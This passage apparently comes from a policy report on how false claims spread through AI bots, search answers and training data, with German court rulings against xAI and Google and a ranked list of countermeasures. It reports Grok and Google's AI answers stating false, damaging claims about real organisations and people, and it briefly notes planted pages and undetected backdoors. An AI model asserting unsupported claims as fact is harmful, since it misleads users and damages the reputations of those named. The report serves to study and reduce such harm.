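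Before releasing a model, a developer could ask it and the previous version the same questions with web search switched off. Suppose the old model had no information about Nether Quell, and the new one confidently dates a spoon race to 1741. The developer would search the training data for the claim and count how many independent sources it came from. Most new claims will be true, because the world changes, so reviewers would need to focus on those that rest on a single source or on many copies.

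A developer can't ask about every village, but it could generate questions about claims that suddenly became common in the newly collected text. The check would also miss backdoors.

### Newsrooms

Reporters should treat a bot's post as the output of a product. Before quoting one, they should find the request that produced it, look for a statement from a named person or an official account, and say so if the company doesn't answer. Ars Technica did most of this within a day when it covered Grok's apology, so it is possible on a deadline. The headline will be less dramatic, and the story may take longer to publish. These checks won't help if another site rewrites the article and removes the context.

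Articles about false answers need to include the correction in the same sentence as the error too, because search software may extract a single sentence. "Eggs do not melt, contrary to what Google's answer box showed" is safer than a sentence that only repeats the error. Nobody has tested how much this would help.

EU rules give limited protection. Publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty applies to text that AI generated, so it does not prevent a reporter from mistaking a bot's reply for a company statement in an article.

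### German rulings on false AI answers

German courts have begun to give companies a legal reason to correct their systems. The ruling most relevant to public-facing bots concerns Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok generated a reply to an X user stating that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a high share of its money from federal funds. The reply cited the news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence for the claim.

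On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) prohibited xAI from repeating the statement, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Grok's reply was still online nearly seven weeks after it appeared. The court rejected the idea that people would discount the claim because an AI had generated it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. In the court's view, xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account.

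In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, applied similar reasoning to Google. An AI Overview had accused a publishing house of running subscription scams, apparently because it mixed the publisher up with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies. Google argued it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court held that the overview was Google's own content because it had a new structure and contained statements that were not in the sources. Google could have compared the answer with its sources but had not done so, even after two complaints.

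Google said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). It has since told The Conversation that AI Overviews "operate like traditional search" in trying to match web content to a query, which is close to the comparison the court rejected.

A court in Aachen followed with a ruling against Google on 24 September. Google's AI Mode, which gives longer, conversational answers, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor complained on the day he learned of the answer and that Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter also failed, and the court prohibited the statements less than four weeks after the first complaint. The court reasoned that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may be true in this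 case, but using a chatbot to check complaints is risky in general. It may also agree with an objection that is wrong, so a person should check the sources.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems generate. He cites a Frankfurt ruling that accepted this in principle under competition law, and a Hamm ruling that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. But the courts' reasoning varies, and the law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich judgment with another that took a different approach. The Hamburg, Munich and Aachen decisions are preliminary injunctions, which courts grant without a full trial.

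These cases don't settle what happens when an AI search tool accurately repeats a planted page. The Munich court gave most weight to the absence of Google's statements from the sources. Comparing an answer with its sources catches that kind of mistake, but it would not have caught Germain's hot-dog ranking, because the page did contain the claim. None of the three courts discussed a user who had deliberately elicited a false answer.

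Even a complete correction may not last. LG Berlin II (2026), in a case about Google's AI answers on perfumes that resemble famous brands, notes that the system writes a new answer for every query and may not produce the same one twice. Google would therefore have to block the false claim in any wording. Legal action also depends on someone having a reason to sue. Companies and doctors can sue to defend their reputations, but a false answer about melting eggs is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

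### What to do first

1. **Search companies should count independent origins and warn about single weak sources.** This protects readers whether the false claim began with a bot, a blogger or a Reddit user. It also applies at the point where a stranger would otherwise receive the claim as fact. It should come with a public test on data voids, because the best evidence so far is from closed collections.
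2. **Bot operators should stop their bots from speaking for the company, repeating links from advertisements or using their own posts as evidence.** These changes are cheap, and each company can make them alone. They rank second because each protects against only one bot.
3. **Operators and search companies should act on complaints within days.** Copies make a false answer much harder to remove, and German courts already expect companies to check a claim once someone has reported it.
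4. **Newsrooms should find the request before they quote a bot.** This costs little and keeps a bot's reply from gaining a newspaper's authority. It depends on thousands of separate editors, so it cannot replace better search tools.
5. **Hosts should label shared chats and keep them out of indexes by default.** EU law already requires much of the marking, but labels will do little until search companies use them.
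6. **Developers should test new models for sudden new claims.** This can wait longer than the other measures because there is so little evidence of harm through training. Keeping records of where training text came from should start now, since a developer may not be able to reconstruct them later.
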